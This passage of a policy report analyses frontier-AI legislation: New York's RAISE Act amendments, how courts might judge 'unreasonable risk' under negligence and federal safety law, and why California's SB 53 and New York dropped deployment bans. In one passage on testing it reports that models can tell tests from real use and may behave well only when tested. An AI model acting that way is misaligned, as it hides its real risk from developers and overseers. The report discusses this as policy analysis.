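The ban and the safeguards duty are worded identically in all three prints. The legislature narrowed them by changing the text around them.

The bill's first print required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, with redactions. It also protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who told the company or the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company had complied with the law. A developer had to have a safety protocol before it started training its first frontier model. The print also voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers, and let courts disregard corporate structures that a company had set up to avoid liability.

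The second print, Senate bill S6953-A, kept all of these duties and introduced the fixed penalties of $10 million and $30 million. The third print, dated 9 June 2025, removed all the duties three days before the vote. According to MultiState, the Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, explained that New York's labour law already covered most of what the whistleblower section did. Without the audits and the whistleblower section, the attorney general lost two of the most likely ways to learn of a breach of the ban.

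The third print also changed what counted as a critical harm. Before that, a crime by an AI model counted if the model acted with "limited human intervention", which would have suited the unattended cyberattack much better than the new wording. Harm by a human attacker counted if the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely". The biological weapon case, in which safeguards were weak, would easily have met that test.

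Some later accounts say that the act Hochul signed contains the deleted duties. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the law firm Jones Walker, states that the signed statute requires annual independent audits and forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns, but the signed text contains neither provision. The article also uses the phrase "limited human intervention", so it probably draws partly on an earlier print of the bill. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* likewise lists third-party audits among the duties in the bill that legislators approved. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), another law-firm summary, matches the final text.

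### Was the ban ever in force?

The original act was in force for eight days, from 19 March 2026, ninety days after it became law, until Governor Hochul signed the amending bill, S8828, on 27 March. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, the amending bill passed the Senate on 28 January and the Assembly on 11 March but did not reach the governor until 20 March, the day after the original act took effect.

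Section 3 of S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026) replaces the ninety-day rule with a fixed start date of 1 January 2027. That section took effect when Hochul signed the bill, and the bill does not backdate it. The ban was therefore in effect from 19 to 26 March, when the new start date suspended it. The old article's repeal and its replacement both take effect on 1 January 2027, so the ban does not return.

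The drafting allows two other readings. Section 5 of the amendment makes the repeal effective on the same date as the 2025 act. Since that act took effect on 19 March, someone could argue that the repeal did too, and that the ban never operated. But S8828 was not yet law on 19 March, and by the time it became law, the start date it referred to had changed to 1 January 2027.

A legislature can probably suspend its own statute, and the new date makes its intention to do so clear. The opposite argument is that a legislature cannot postpone a law that has already started, so the ban stays in force until the repeal at the end of 2026. Law firms have treated the postponement as valid. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes enforcement as delayed until January 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance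 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the same start date for the amended act.

For those eight days, the ban formally applied to frontier models that large developers were already using or selling in New York, because continued use counted as deployment. The amendment does not excuse violations from that period, so a lawsuit over one is conceivable, though it would be surprising. Before the date arrived, Atleson told Cybersecurity Law Report that he did not think anybody in the state government was "treating that date as real". Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine expected most companies to put little effort into complying with a text that the legislature was about to replace.

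## How would anyone have decided that a risk was unreasonable?

Neither SB 1047 nor the original RAISE Act defined "unreasonable risk". The phrase comes from negligence law, and Congress has used it in several safety statutes. Its meaning varies by context, and for some frontier models the choice of meaning would have determined whether a release was lawful.

### Who would have judged, and when

The developer would have made the first judgment. California's bill would have required it to plan its tests before training, using a procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the finished model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. A model can be capable of a harm that its safeguards make very unlikely, so a company could have found its model capable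 of such harm and still released it lawfully. The text in AGORA doesn't require the developer to write down a conclusion that the remaining risk was reasonable.

New York's bill also required developers to plan a test for unreasonable risk. According to the New York State Senate's text, the testing procedure also had to examine whether someone could misuse the model, modify it, run it with more computing power or use it to build another frontier model, and whether the model could evade its developer's control.

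In California, auditors and employees would also have had to judge whether a risk was unreasonable. The yearly audit covered compliance with the whole section containing the ban, so an auditor arguably had to form a view on whether a release was too risky. Most auditors would probably have only checked that the company had followed its protocol. Employees could report a model they had reasonable cause to believe posed an unreasonable risk, even if their employer had broken no law.

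In practice, the attorney general would have judged a model's risk after its release, because neither state's bill required advance notice of a launch. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) states that California's attorney general could sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent, but that limit applied only to penalties.

A court would have made the final decision. Under the usual civil standard, the state would have had to show that the risk was more likely than not unreasonable. It would not have had to show that a disaster was likely, so an attorney general could have won by proving a 1% chance of catastrophe if the court thought 1% was too much. If the state had requested an urgent injunction, a judge would have had to decide within days or weeks, probably after hearing the developer's experts contradict the state's.

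### Weighing a precaution against a disaster

The best-known test for negligence dates from 1947. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore, and a federal appeals judge, Learned Hand, had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He wrote that the answer depended on three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P), and the size of the loss if the accident happened (L). An owner who skips the precaution is negligent if

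B < P × L

The right-hand side is the expected loss, meaning the average loss per year if the same situation were repeated over and over.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a frontier model could help someone carry out an attack causing $1 billion of damage, and that a safeguard costing $5 million a year would prevent it. If the yearly probability of the attack is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. The safeguard costs fifty times that, so a company that leaves it out is not negligent. If the probability is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 million a year, twice the cost of the safeguard, and leaving it out is negligent. The company becomes negligent once the probability exceeds 1 in 200.

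Real safeguards reduce a risk without eliminating it, so a court should compare their cost with the loss they avert. If the $5 million safeguard stops half of the attacks, it averts an expected $5 million a year at the higher probability of 1 in 100, which equals its cost. A company would then have a respectable argument for going without it even if everyone agreed on that probability.

Applying the formula requires putting a dollar value on deaths. New York's act implied a value of $10 million per death or serious injury, since it treated 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion of damage as equivalent thresholds. The US Department of Transportation has in recent years used roughly $13 million per death prevented.

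The test so far applies to the duty to install safeguards. Under the ban on release, the precaution is withholding the model, which is a far greater burden than installing safeguards. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential 1965 summary of American case law, calls a risk unreasonable if it outweighs "what the law regards as the utility of the act". The utility of releasing a model includes whatever its customers gain from it.

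Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a release would bring its users and developer $400 million of benefit a year. If a disaster would cause a loss of $1 billion, the release is unreasonable only if the yearly chance of disaster is above 40%. No developer would knowingly go near that figure. If the loss would be $100 billion, the limit falls to 0.4%, or 1 in 250. A court that applied Hand's formula strictly would therefore have found few valuable models in breach of the ban for harms near the statutory thresholds. The ban would have applied mainly to models that risked much larger disasters or offered the public little.

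If a rival already sells a similar model, withholding the new one costs customers less, but it also prevents less harm.

### Measuring the probability before release

The two probabilities in the safeguard example differ by a factor of 100, and a developer could reach either one by making plausible guesses. Suppose that 40 people a year try to use a model to build a biological weapon, that 1 in 5 of them get past its safeguards, and that 1 in 800 of those cause a disaster. The yearly probability is 40 × 1/5 × 1/800, or 1 in 100. Now suppose that only 8 people try, that 1 in 5 still get past the safeguards, and that 1 in 16,000 of those cause a disaster. The yearly probability is then 1 in 10,000. These figures are also invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

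Testing helps most in estimating the middle number, because a company can pay people to attack its safeguards and count how often they succeed. It helps somewhat with the last number and hardly at all with the first, which depends on how many dangerous people exist and what they know about the model.

Experience would not settle the matter quickly either, because ten years would probably pass without a disaster whether the yearly chance of one was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The chance of a decade without one is about 90% in the first case and 99.9% in the second.

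Published work from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns what models can do, which is only part of what the formula requires. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against weapons misuse because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold. In one of its trials, people who drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. This is useful evidence of extra danger, but turning scores on written plans into a yearly probability of mass casualties takes several more steps, each of them guesswork.

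Capability is itself hard to measure. Brookings noted in 2024 that developers struggle to draw out everything a large language model can do and that best practices were still developing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review by an international panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that tests can overestimate or underestimate danger because test conditions differ from real use. The 2026 edition reported that testing before release had become harder, partly because more models can tell a test from real use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would lead its developer to underestimate its risk.

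The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the 2025 report as background in its analysis of SB 53, a disclosure bill. The report warned that acting early on thin evidence can lead to unnecessary or useless measures, while waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible". This tradeoff is at least as relevant to a ban based on risk, since somebody has to decide which side bears the consequences of uncertainty. Under both bans the state had to prove its case, so uncertainty would usually have favoured release.

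Hand himself did not think courts could put numbers into his formula. In a 1949 opinion he wrote that the cost of care was the only one of its three quantities that could ever be estimated in figures, and often not even that. Judges rarely give the formula to juries. They ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, which a jury can answer without putting a number on the risk. A court could have treated a frontier model the same way, perhaps by reasoning that a company whose testers had broken its safeguards in an afternoon should not have released a model with weapons expertise. That standard is easy to apply when safeguards fail so quickly, but it gives much less guidance when the testers needed four months.

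### The same phrase in federal safety laws

Three federal statutes use "unreasonable risk", and they differ on whether cost counts.

Since Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to decide whether an industrial chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". The agency considers cost only afterwards, when it chooses among restrictions, and the restrictions it chooses must be enough to remove the unreasonable risk. Under the earlier law the agency weighed cost from the start, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of its ban on asbestos, largely because the agency had not shown that a less burdensome rule would fail.

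A standard for unreasonable risk that leaves out cost still needs a threshold. The EPA has generally used benchmarks between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000 for a person's extra lifetime risk of cancer, without treating either as a strict limit. It can estimate that risk from animal experiments and the health records of exposed workers.

The Consumer Product Safety Act, which covers household goods, instead requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to make two findings before it issues a safety standard: that the standard is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury, and that its benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs. In a 1977 case about bicycles, a federal appeals court said that the word "unreasonable" called for weighing the severity and likelihood of the injury against the harm that the rule does to manufacturers and consumers, a balancing test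 like the one in tort law.

The same act includes a closer parallel to the bans on AI models. A company must report to the Commission if it learns that its own product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, so the company is the first to judge whether a risk is unreasonable, as an AI developer would have been. The Commission's regulations list what the company should consider: the product's usefulness, how many people it exposes, how severe and how likely the injury is, the state of the art, and whether a safer design is feasible. California and New York could have put a similar list beside their bans, but neither did.

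Vehicle law resembles the AI bills in another way, because carmakers certify their own vehicles and no official approves a model before sale. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 defines safety as protection against unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury in them, and regulators can order a recall over a safety defect. Courts have described judging whether a risk is unreasonable as a common-sense balancing of safety against cost. But in 1977 a federal appeals court gave little weight to General Motors' argument that a steering part in some old Cadillacs usually failed at low speed and had hurt few people. The court found the risk unreasonable because drivers were suddenly losing control of their steering and more failures were certain to come.

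### Which reading a court might have chosen

In a hypothetical release with no better safeguard available, the model brings $400 million of benefit a year and carries a 1 in 500 yearly chance that someone uses it in an attack that kills 5,000 people. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year. These numbers are invented. The table gives the likely result under each approach.

| Approach | What the court weighs | Likely result |
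|---|---|---|
| Negligence and consumer products | Expected deaths, at $13 million each ($130 million a year), against $400 million of benefit | Lawful |
| Chemicals since 2016 | The risk alone | Depends on the benchmark |
| Vehicle recalls | Whether a grave hazard is sure to recur | Unclear: the hazard is grave but may never occur |

Under the chemicals approach, an agency following the EPA's usual practice might not act. Ten deaths a year among 330 million Americans is a lifetime risk of about 2 in a million for each person, which is near the strict end of the EPA's range. But the benchmarks are meant for hazards that harm people one at a time, and they don't treat 5,000 deaths on one day as worse than the same number over five centuries.

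Courts in both states would probably have started from negligence law, where the phrase comes from. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* calls unreasonable risk "an extremely common legal standard". The history of the chemicals law also suggests this, because Congress had to add express words to exclude cost from the decision, and neither state legislature included such words.

There is a respectable case for applying the stricter approach to California's ban. The ban left out the words "reasonable care". An earlier draft told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. The Assembly privacy committee consulted a dictionary and worried that "refrain" might only require a company to try its best not to release the model, so it proposed a flat prohibition. These choices suggest that legislators wanted the decision to depend on the model's danger, regardless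 of the developer's effort. They leave open whether a court should weigh that danger against the model's benefits.

A court might well have compromised by weighing benefits to the public, giving little or no weight to the developer's profits, and refusing to let convenience for millions of users offset a serious chance of mass death. The *Restatement* leaves room for this, since it counts only the utility that the law recognises. That court would have moved well away from Hand's arithmetic, and it would have had to say how high a chance of mass death must be to count as serious.

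A New York court would have faced the same choice with fewer clues. The legislature used "unreasonable risk" in both the ban and the safeguards duty, and a judge would normally give the phrase the same meaning in each. Balancing fits naturally with the safeguards duty, because a court can compare the cost of a filter or monitoring system with the risk it reduces.

### What help the bills gave

Section 22606(b) of SB 1047 listed four factors for judging whether a developer had "exercised reasonable care", such as how its protocol compared with its rivals', so on a literal reading they did not apply to the ban. A court could still have used them as evidence. A developer that had investigated thoroughly would have had a better estimate of the risk to show the judge. Without a thorough investigation, it would have had little ground to object if the judge believed the state's expert.

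The factors were originally meant for jury instructions. In the June 2024 version, the proposed Frontier Model Division had to consider five of them when drafting model instructions, which the state's Judicial Council could adopt or ignore. One was whether following the protocol fully "might plausibly have avoided causing a particular harm". That question applies only after a disaster, and the final list has no equivalent. CJAC, the Civil Justice Association of California, attacked the instructions as part of a scheme to help litigation against developers. Moving the remaining factors into the bill itself required judges to consider them.

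Industry practice had a broader role, because developers had to consider industry best practices and guidance from standard-setting bodies "in fulfilling" any obligation under the chapter, including the ban. Comparison with rivals reassures a company that does what everyone else does, but it is a weak test for the public if all the leading companies overlook the same risk. Hand had made this point in an earlier case from 1932, when he held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios even though hardly anyone in the trade supplied them. He wrote that a whole industry may have lagged behind in adopting new devices.

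The only help in interpreting the ban's phrase "unreasonable risk" was the Government Operations Agency's yearly guidance, which had to cover "preventing unreasonable risks" of critical harm and could describe the developer's duties in more detail. As thezvi pointed out, the guidance was not mandatory. But a developer had to consider it, and a judge with nothing better would probably have relied on it heavily.

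The first guidance was not due until 1 January 2027, a year after penalties would have begun, so a company could have been fined under a standard that the bill left undefined and the state had not yet explained. The guidance also had to be consistent with that of the US AI Safety Institute, which would have tied California's standard to a federal body that the Trump administration renamed and redirected in June 2025.

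New York's act listed no factors, offered no guidance and gave no agency the power to make rules. The closest equivalent was a yearly review of the safety protocol, which had to consider changes in a model's abilities and industry best practices. A court would have relied mostly on the company's own protocol, its test records and the protocols its competitors had published. Developers would therefore have had considerable influence over the standard, because the documents they wrote would have been the best available evidence of what was reasonable.

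### Was the phrase too vague?

Opponents of both bills said that companies could not know what was required of them. In the Assembly committee's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a group of trade associations, called the requirements "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible". *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, called the bill "impossible to navigate". Both groups were criticizing versions that still asked for reasonable assurance or for statements about hazardous capabilities. Legislators later removed those requirements but kept the undefined phrase in the ban.

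New York's RAISE Act gave no examples, metrics or probability thresholds for an unreasonable risk, and Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argues that the attorney general would therefore have been making the law. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which had supported regulation, also called some of the act's key definitions "overly broad/unclear". The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI, called the standard "subjective" and said that open-source developers could not foresee every misuse.

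Part of this is wrong. The attorney general's opinion would not have bound anyone until a court agreed with it. The test was also objective in the legal sense, since it depended on what a reasonable person would accept, not on what the developer or the attorney general believed. No version of "unreasonable risk" would have required anyone to foresee every misuse. Negligence law covers foreseeable risks and has never required perfection.

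The usual reply is that negligence law has always worked case by case. In its April 2024 analysis, California's Senate Judiciary Committee began its list of existing law on injury with a Civil Code section that makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care". Surgeons, builders and drug companies work under that duty without a numerical threshold. Brookings similarly thought the change to "reasonable care" in August 2024 made the law more certain, because courts had centuries of precedent to apply. Anthropic counted "clarifying the standard of care" among the bill's benefits in its August letter to Newsom, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

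A constitutional challenge to the standard as too vague would probably have failed. Courts strike down laws that don't give people fair warning of what they forbid, but they tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses than in criminal laws. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law because judges had to estimate the risk posed by an imagined typical version of a crime. In the same opinion, the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did. The deployment bans would have applied to the actual release of a model, which fits that description, although a court would still have had to imagine the attack.

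Vagueness is a stronger practical objection to the bans than to negligence law in general. Surgeons can consult thousands of decided cases and the complication rates for each operation, but a frontier developer would have had no decided cases and might have had no disasters from which to estimate the risk. The precedents that Brookings had in mind concern how carefully people behaved, so they would have helped more in applying SB 1047's duties of care than in applying a ban that depended on the risk remaining after precautions. Negligence suits also usually follow an injury, when at least the size of the loss is known.

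Legislators could have kept the ban and made "unreasonable risk" more precise by saying whether benefits counted, copying the Consumer Product Safety Commission's list of considerations, or naming an agency to make binding rules. Any of these would have given developers more guidance than the bills did. A numerical limit would only have looked clearer, because with the evidence available, people would have argued over whether a risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 instead of whether it was reasonable.

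Economic critics had a different complaint, which Hand's formula helps explain. Project DISCO, a blog run by a computer industry association, argued that duties should fall on the "least-cost avoider", meaning whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply, and that New York had put them all on the original developer. This is a good point for some harms, since a power company may be able to patch its substations for less than it would cost to withhold a model from everyone. It is much weaker for a biological weapon, because the others who could prevent the attack are the attacker and the public health system. Brookings cited an estimate that a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so the cheapest effective precaution for open models may have been not publishing them.

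## Why did California pass SB 53 without a prohibition?

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, left the deployment prohibition out of SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Neither Newsom's veto message nor Wiener's announcement of SB 53's main provisions mentions the prohibition. Any explanation has to be inferred from their statements, what other people asked for, and the order of events.

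### Who wanted SB 1047 signed

By September 2024 the bill had divided AI companies, researchers and California's Democrats. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, trade groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce, and several of the state's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. They argued mainly that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models.

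Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for research behind modern AI, wanted Newsom to sign SB 1047. So did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply with it. Anthropic leaned towards supporting the bill but did not fully endorse it.

Twelve days before the veto, Newsom said at a technology conference in San Francisco that he worried about the bill's chilling effect, especially on open-source developers.

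### What Newsom objected to

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted most of the veto message in its July 2025 analysis of SB 53. In the message, Newsom objected to the vetoed bill's threshold, its neglect of how a model is used, and its lack of an empirical basis.

Newsom wrote that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the large ones that SB 1047 covered, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". This objection is about which models the bill covered, so it would apply equally to a bill that only required companies to publish documents.

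He also wrote that the bill "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performs them, whether or not anyone uses the system in a high-risk setting. That is a fair description of the safety protocol and the audits but a poor one of the ban, which took better account of the setting than any other part of the bill. For example, a company that used a dangerous model only to sort its own invoices, on computers that no outsider could reach, would probably not have created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties.

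The complaint about evidence is more relevant to the ban. Newsom wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he pointed to work by the federal AI Safety Institute and his own agencies. A ban based on risk needs better evidence than a disclosure rule does, because a court has to estimate the risk. But Newsom made only the general point about evidence, not this argument. His summary of the bill at the start of the message mentioned safeguards, policies and the new Board of Frontier Models, but not the ban.

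Newsom also rejected some of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He called for "severe consequences for bad actors". Nothing in the message rules out a later ban based on better evidence.

### The expert group and "trust but verify"

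On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had asked three academics to help the state develop "workable guardrails" for generative AI. They were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former California Supreme Court justice. Li had criticised SB 1047 in *Fortune* that August, saying it would harm open-source and academic research. Bengio, who had supported the bill, was one of the outside reviewers of the group's draft.

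The group published its draft in March 2025 and its final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) summed up its approach as "trust but verify". The report argued that AI companies know more than anyone else about their models, so the state should draw on that knowledge, but also make companies publish it and let outsiders check it.

The argument relies heavily on history. Tobacco companies had research showing that smoking was harmful, but they paid for campaigns to cast doubt on it. The first federal warning label, in 1966, was a single mild sentence. Energy companies accurately modelled global warming while telling the public that the science was uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues concluded from the tobacco case that disclosure is necessary but not enough, because companies can distort evidence that is already public. They used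 the energy case to argue for independent assessment.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also uses the early internet to argue for acting early on AI, including on harms that nobody has yet observed. In 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program infected 5–10% of all computers on the internet within a day. A court convicted the student, but the weaknesses in the network's design remained, and fixing them later was harder because so many people had built on it.

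Their recommendations fall into these main areas:

- **Disclosure.** Companies should publish information about risks and safeguards, cybersecurity, testing before release, effects after release, and how they obtain training data, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), a law-firm summary.
- **Outside evaluation.** Independent evaluators should assess models, with legal protection for doing so. The report gives three reasons: there are thousands of potential evaluators, they have more varied backgrounds than company staff, and they have no commercial ties to the developer.
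- **Incident reporting.** Developers should have to report serious incidents, and users should be able to.
- **Whistleblowers.** Protection should extend to employees who report dangerous conduct even if it is legal.

The report takes no position on SB 1047 or any other bill. None of its eight principles includes a ban on risky releases, a licence, or official approval before release. Its discussion of whistleblowers, which the Assembly committee quotes, comes closest to the problem that SB 1047's ban addressed. A company could release a model without following its own safety protocol, and so create an obvious risk, without breaking any existing law. The report proposes protecting an employee who discloses such a release, but does not propose forbidding the release.

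The group also praised some regulation that goes further than its own proposals for AI, including the rules for pesticides. Under federal law, a company generally cannot sell a pesticide until the Environmental Protection Agency has registered it, and the agency must consider whether the product would cause "unreasonable adverse effects". This standard is close to SB 1047's, but the pesticide law also requires approval in advance. The group used the example to show that well-designed rules can support both innovation and public trust, but did not recommend the same system for AI.

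Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with disclosure because the evidence on the most serious risks was growing but inconclusive, and experts disagreed on whether large-scale harm was months or decades away. They therefore favoured policies that would produce more evidence. They described incident reporting as a first step towards weighing the costs and benefits of further regulation, which leaves the question of a ban open.

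The evidence had changed since the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed its early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. If Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because the risks lacked an empirical basis, that reason was weaker by the time his own experts reported.

### From a computing bill to a disclosure bill

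SB 53 began as a much smaller bill that protected whistleblowers at AI companies and laid the groundwork for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The state Senate passed an early version by 37 votes to 0, before Wiener added any duty to publish safety plans, so that vote is not evidence of support for the later additions.

Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 in July, three weeks after the expert group reported and about a week after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium on state AI laws. He announced the change in a 9 July press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The new text required the largest developers to publish safety protocols and a report on each new model, and to tell the attorney general about serious incidents.

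Under the July text of SB 53, if releasing a model "would pose a catastrophic risk", the developer had to publish its reasons for releasing it, how it had made the decision, and the limitations of its assessments. The casualty threshold was then 100 deaths or serious injuries, twice the final figure. The bill therefore covered the case of a company releasing a model it knew to be that dangerous, and required only an explanation. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop such a release if the risk was unreasonable.

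On 16 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published amendments that Wiener had accepted, most of which made the bill stricter. The committee's main addition was a yearly independent audit of whether developers had followed their own protocols. It compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. There were few qualified AI auditors, so the committee delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

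By 5 September, most of the additions had been removed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the cuts in its analysis for an 11 September hearing and said they were meant "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the three stages, using the committee's two analyses.

| | Text of 8 July | With the committee's amendments, 16 July | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
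| Ban on risky releases | None | None | None |
| Published reasons for releasing a model | Only if release would pose a catastrophic risk | For every new model | Not required |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Those that had trained a model with over 10^26 operations | The same, with over $100 million in yearly revenue | The same, with over $500 million |
| Report to the state when a model first reaches the company's own danger threshold | No | Yes, within 15 days | No |
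| Independent audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | Left blank | $10 million, for repeated and knowing violations that created serious danger | $1 million |

None of these texts contained a deployment prohibition, and the two parts of the bill that predate July had no obvious place for one. The committee's comparison of the two bills mentioned the ban in SB 1047 and described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency.

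Even the strictest version of the bill, in mid-July, did not prohibit releasing a dangerous model. A developer that published accurate reports and followed its protocol could have released one without penalty. The model's danger affected the size of the penalty only if the developer broke another rule, such as the rule against misleading statements.

The reporting rule, though soon dropped, may have mattered because it could have let the attorney general learn before a model's release that a company had reached its danger threshold during testing. But the bill gave the attorney general no power to stop the release on that ground, so the warning would have been useful mainly for bringing a case under some other law.

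### The reasons people gave

Senator Scott Wiener said that SB 53 struck "the right balance" between innovation and safety. He argued that it would turn promises companies had already made into legal duties, so that careful companies would not lose ground to careless ones. He also presented the new provisions as an application of the expert group's recommendations. These are reasons for requiring disclosure, but they do not explain why he left out the ban, which SB 1047 had combined with disclosure requirements.

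The bill's sponsors, including the Secure AI Project, matched each main provision to a recommendation in the expert report. In their letter to the Assembly committee, they emphasised that the bill set no specific technical standards and asked for little beyond what large companies already did voluntarily. This argument was a good way to win votes, but it also implies that the bill would change leading companies' behaviour less than SB 1047 would have.

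Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September. The company told the Assembly committee that the bill relied on disclosure instead of "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It thought that without the bill, competition might push companies to cut back their safety programmes and publish less about them. Its criticism of mandates fits SB 1047's shutdown and cybersecurity requirements better than the ban, which prescribed no technical measures.

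Anthropic may also have influenced the details of SB 53. The committee took the bill's $100 million revenue threshold from a proposal Anthropic published on 7 July, one day before Wiener's amendments appeared.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the committee in July that they appreciated the bill's focus on transparency compared with SB 1047, but they opposed it unless Wiener amended it. They wanted narrower definitions, less detailed disclosure and 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. By September they had fewer demands but still objected to using company size to decide who was covered. They pointed out that DeepSeek, a Chinese company much smaller than the big American companies, had built a powerful model, and they quoted the expert group's warning against such thresholds.

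These groups said that the law should "focus on model risk, not developer size". They wanted the state to decide which models to regulate based on the models' capabilities, and then to impose modest duties. They were not asking for the return of SB 1047's ban, although it also focused on risk among the models that the bill covered.

Chamber of Progress, which had opposed SB 1047, opposed SB 53 outright. It called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and said that published details could help attackers. In its July letter, it also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was in SB 1047 but not in the July text of SB 53. Some of the opposition seems to have carried over from the year before largely unchanged.

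Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, and said that it balanced protecting communities with letting the AI industry thrive. He did not say that he signed it because it lacked a ban.

### What decided it?

There is good evidence that the veto led Wiener to write a lighter bill. He needed a signature from the same governor, whose term ran until January 2027. The Legislature could have overridden a veto, but it had not done so since about 1980. Wiener also waited for the governor's experts to finish their report before adding safety rules, which he based on it. None of this shows that Newsom objected to the ban in particular. Wiener did not say that he left it out to get the bill signed, so that motive is an inference, though a plausible one.

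The law Newsom signed in 2025 has two features similar to ones he objected to when he vetoed the 2024 bill. SB 53 still selects models by training compute, and it still applies regardless of how a model is used. It also adds a threshold for company revenue, which has even less to do with how dangerous a model is. The most likely explanation is that he cared about the threshold in 2024 because of the requirements attached to it. Covering the wrong model costs its developer little if the law only requires documents, but it could cost a great deal if the law can take the model off the market.

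On this reading, the ban probably contributed to the veto, along with the audits, the liability rules and the duties before training. But Newsom did not rank these provisions in his message, and he might have vetoed the bill even without the ban.

The expert report clearly influenced what SB 53 contains, but its influence on what the bill omits is harder to establish. The report made no recommendation on a ban, so Wiener could leave one out and still say he had followed it. If he had put the ban back, he could not have cited the report in support of it. Still, legislators did not treat the report as binding. They dropped the audits although the report called outside assessment essential, and they kept a company-size threshold although it advised against generic ones.

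Lobbying is the best documented cause of the September cuts, because the committee explicitly said the changes were a response to opponents. It cannot explain the missing ban in the same way, because the July text that companies were lobbying to change already had no ban.

Lobbying against SB 1047 might have indirectly shaped SB 53 by bringing about Newsom's veto. His concern about small models closely resembled one that the trade groups say they raised against SB 1047, and he gave Li, a public critic of the bill, a leading role in designing its replacement. But he had rejected OpenAI's main argument, that only Congress should act. The overlap shows that he found some of the industry's arguments persuasive or useful, though it doesn't show whether companies changed his mind or whether political pressure mattered more than the arguments.

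A shortage of votes is unlikely to be why Wiener did not try again to pass a ban. California's legislators had passed one the year before, and legislators in New York, another large Democratic state, passed the RAISE Act with a deployment prohibition on 12 June 2025, five days before the California group published its final report. The comparison with New York is rough because its legislators did not have to work around a veto of a similar bill.

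## Why did New York remove its prohibition?

In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with that of California's SB 53, which had no ban on deployment. The act's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated with her for ten days and recovered several provisions, but not New York's ban. The reasons that Hochul, the sponsors and the companies gave at the time concern the bill as a whole, so the reason for removing the ban has to be inferred from what each side asked for and when.

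### Why the bill waited six months

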